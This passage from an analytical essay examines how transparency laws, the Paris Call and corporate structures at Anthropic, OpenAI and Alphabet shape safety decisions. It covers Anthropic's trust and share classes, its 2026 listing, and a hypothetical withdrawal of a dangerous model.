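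SB 53 also lets each company largely decide what its framework contains, which rewards modest promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to satisfy such laws, separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal duties covered in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The most ambitious promises may therefore be the hardest for a state to enforce, though SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

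Law can restore a commitment that a company has dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A year later, it included "harmful manipulation", a closely related risk, in the document it wrote to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The European code lists that risk, so every developer that signs the code must address it.

Anthropic supported transparency laws, but Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that these and similar measures "are not enough" but "have felt like all that was possible." The laws require a rival to disclose what it does about catastrophic risk, whereas Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise was that a rival might do too little.

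On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so a signatory that slowed down would still face some of its strongest competitors.

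## Can ownership and board structure protect safety decisions from investors?

The state laws and the Paris Call largely leave each developer to decide when a model is too dangerous to sell. The company's directors have the final say, and the shareholders who normally elect them usually want profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given someone else the power to choose most or all of their directors.

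### What directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may look after customers, staff or the public only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In practice, a board can usually argue that a safe product avoids lawsuits and keeps customers, and judges rarely second-guess the board. The argument is harder to make for a safeguard that reduces sales and protects only outsiders.

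Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't set weights for the three, so a board could give up half the company's profits for safety, or almost none, and claim in either case to have balanced them.

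Very few people can challenge that balance in court. The public purpose does not give directors a duty to members of the public, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue over how directors strike the balance. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, 2% of Anthropic would cost $30 billion. But $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the price of the November sale, so a pension fund or a group of employees could bring a case.

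Investors who sued directors over a safety decision would probably lose. The law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. Owning a lot of shares does not by itself count as a conflict.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule in July 2026 to MPower, a student lender. MPower was short of cash and let two of its own lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, down from $15.50 in its last funding round. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the suit. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, but the court held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation.

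### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has added two special powers to this legal form. One belongs to its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the other to its seven co-founders. The company has five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes in its share filing:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
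| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' holding company (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything else | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust has five seats, and its members choose their own successors. They are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a physicist and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, with one seat empty. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their power comes from choosing four of the seven directors.

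The founders vote on the other three seats through their holding company, the Founder LLC, which decides by majority. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of those seats. A founder who quits or sells too many shares can lose membership of the LLC, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of another Reuters article. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, so public investors have real influence only in that case.

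The founders lose control once the LLC has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust would then hold the most power in the company. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, so investors would need several years to replace the board.

The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees probably take part through their Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries a vote on specified protections.

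Investors seem to have had this power before the listing. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The exact rules were hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, as LessWrong contributor loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

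### The share sale

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), a sale worth $81.3 billion and the largest stock market debut on record. The shares closed the next day at just over $97, about 17% higher (Stan, 2026).

The banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the sale's total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting stock. Existing shareholders who sold received part of the combined proceeds. Anthropic received the rest, about $117.6 billion before fees, which raised the money available to it to about $264 billion.

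### What changes when the public owns shares

Public shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. They paid $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly. Listed companies normally report results every quarter, so delaying a launch from late March to April could turn a good quarter into a disappointing one and bring the share price down, even if it barely changed the year's sales.

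When a company's share price falls sharply, shareholders often sue, saying that the company misled them. These lawsuits could help safety, because a company that hides an alarming test result risks having to pay everyone who bought shares while the result was hidden. Like the states' suits against OpenAI, they could also lead executives to promise less.

Staff have a personal stake in the share price too. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). An employee with 50,000 shares could have sold 5,000 for about $485,000 and kept shares worth about $4.4 million. If withdrawing a model then cut the share price by 20%, that employee would lose about $870,000. This is an uncomfortable position for a tester whose job is to look for reasons to withdraw models. However, a tester who has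 sold $485,000 of shares can also better afford to resign in protest.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the sale price, and so would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge makes a founder's personal fortune less dependent on the share price. But a founder who cares about the charities still wants a high price, since every 10% fall would reduce the donation by about $1.6 billion.

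The founders would keep control of the company after fulfilling their pledges. Together they own roughly a tenth of it. If they gave away 80% of that stake, they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a charity and finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust appoints four of seven. Gioino reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

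The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, set conditions before letting OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee can require safeguards or even halt a model's release. On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's, who must weigh safety against profit.

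The weakness is that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company board they are supposed to overrule. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. He said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms on the grounds that its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so it may soon have reason to ask.

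Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its change of direction, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, and OpenAI's new structure remains in place.

OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal power may have little effect in practice. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without staff, and Altman was back within days. The directors who had pushed for safety then lost their seats.

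### Google has no special structure

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company with no trust and no legally stated public purpose. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes because their shares carry ten votes each, so they are about as secure against outside investors as Anthropic's founders. Share structures like this are common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

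Alphabet's other businesses can cover the cost of delaying a model, so they probably protect its safety decisions better than its legal form does. But the board divides its attention between AI, advertising, video and cloud computing, and no director is specifically responsible for asking whether a model is too dangerous.

### A test: withdrawing a profitable model

Suppose each company sells a model that earns $1 billion a month. New tests show that it can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and no filter reliably prevents this. The directors learn of this, and the chief executive wants to keep selling the model while engineers look for a fix.

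| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order the withdrawal? | The board | The board or the Foundation's safety committee | Alphabet's board |
| What must directors consider? | Profit, the people affected and the public purpose | On safety, only the mission | Shareholders' long-term interests |
| Who can replace or overrule them? | The trust can replace four of seven. Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The Foundation can replace them all | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
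| Who can sue if the model stays on sale? | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2% of the company. The attorneys general can enforce their conditions | Shareholders, if directors ignored a serious risk |

At Anthropic, four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and order the withdrawal. But in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board could split three to three. Under the rules before the listing, loops writes, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule still applied and the seat was still empty, Amodei would decide. The trust could prevent this by filling the seat, and it could replace a director whose vote it disagreed with, but it could not order the withdrawal itself.

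Investors who lost money on the withdrawal would have a weak case, because the directors were informed and had good reasons. But the same legal protection would also cover directors who read the test results, discussed the danger and voted to keep selling. A shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with that decision. This might be possible if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder if the model were only slightly too good at hacking.

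OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to act. It does not need the chief executive's consent, and its members have no duty to weigh the $1 billion a month. But staff might oppose a withdrawal because their shares could fall in value, and the events of 2023 suggest that their opposition could stop it.

Alphabet's board could withdraw the model at a lower cost than either rival, and could easily defend doing so as a way to avoid ruinous lawsuits. Ordinary shareholders can also sue directors who ignore a danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Shareholders could bring a similar suit against directors at any of the three companies, but such suits usually come after people have died.

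### Do these structures protect safety or the founders?

On one reading, Anthropic's structure has benefited its founders more than it has benefited safety. Before the listing, The Information reported that the special shares were meant to insulate Amodei and his colleagues from outside shareholders. The Class F share doesn't require the founders to use it for safety, and they could just as well use it to build more powerful models faster. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

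Protecting management from investors also protects it from those who want more caution. Meta's management spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. Those shareholders could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that investors are far more likely to press for growth than for caution, and that the founders' views on safety led them to leave OpenAI and at times to depart from their rivals' practice. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety, though the decision also helped its more profitable products. The company also announced its six-week training delay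 soon after listing. A board that answered to ordinary investors might have hesitated, although the share price rose, so the founders did not have to defy anyone.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue against giving safety guardians more power. They criticise both OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed" people override investors. Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the next year it gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent, much as OpenAI's did in 2023. Fried thought Anthropic's arrangement more workable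 because investors could remove guardians who went too far, which would keep them moderate.

That argument is weaker now that founders and employees, who run the company and own much of its stock, appear to be the ones who can overrule the trust. If the trust demanded a withdrawal that the founders opposed, it would depend on the goodwill of people with a great deal to lose. The founders' control makes caution easier as long as they want to be careful. If they stop wanting to, the trust can appoint different directors, but the founders and employees may overrule it.

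Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by letting its trust halt a release directly, as OpenAI's committee can, or by giving a public official the right to enforce its public purpose. OpenAI accepted such outside supervision only because it began as a charity and needed the attorneys general to let it restructure. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no official had the same power over it.
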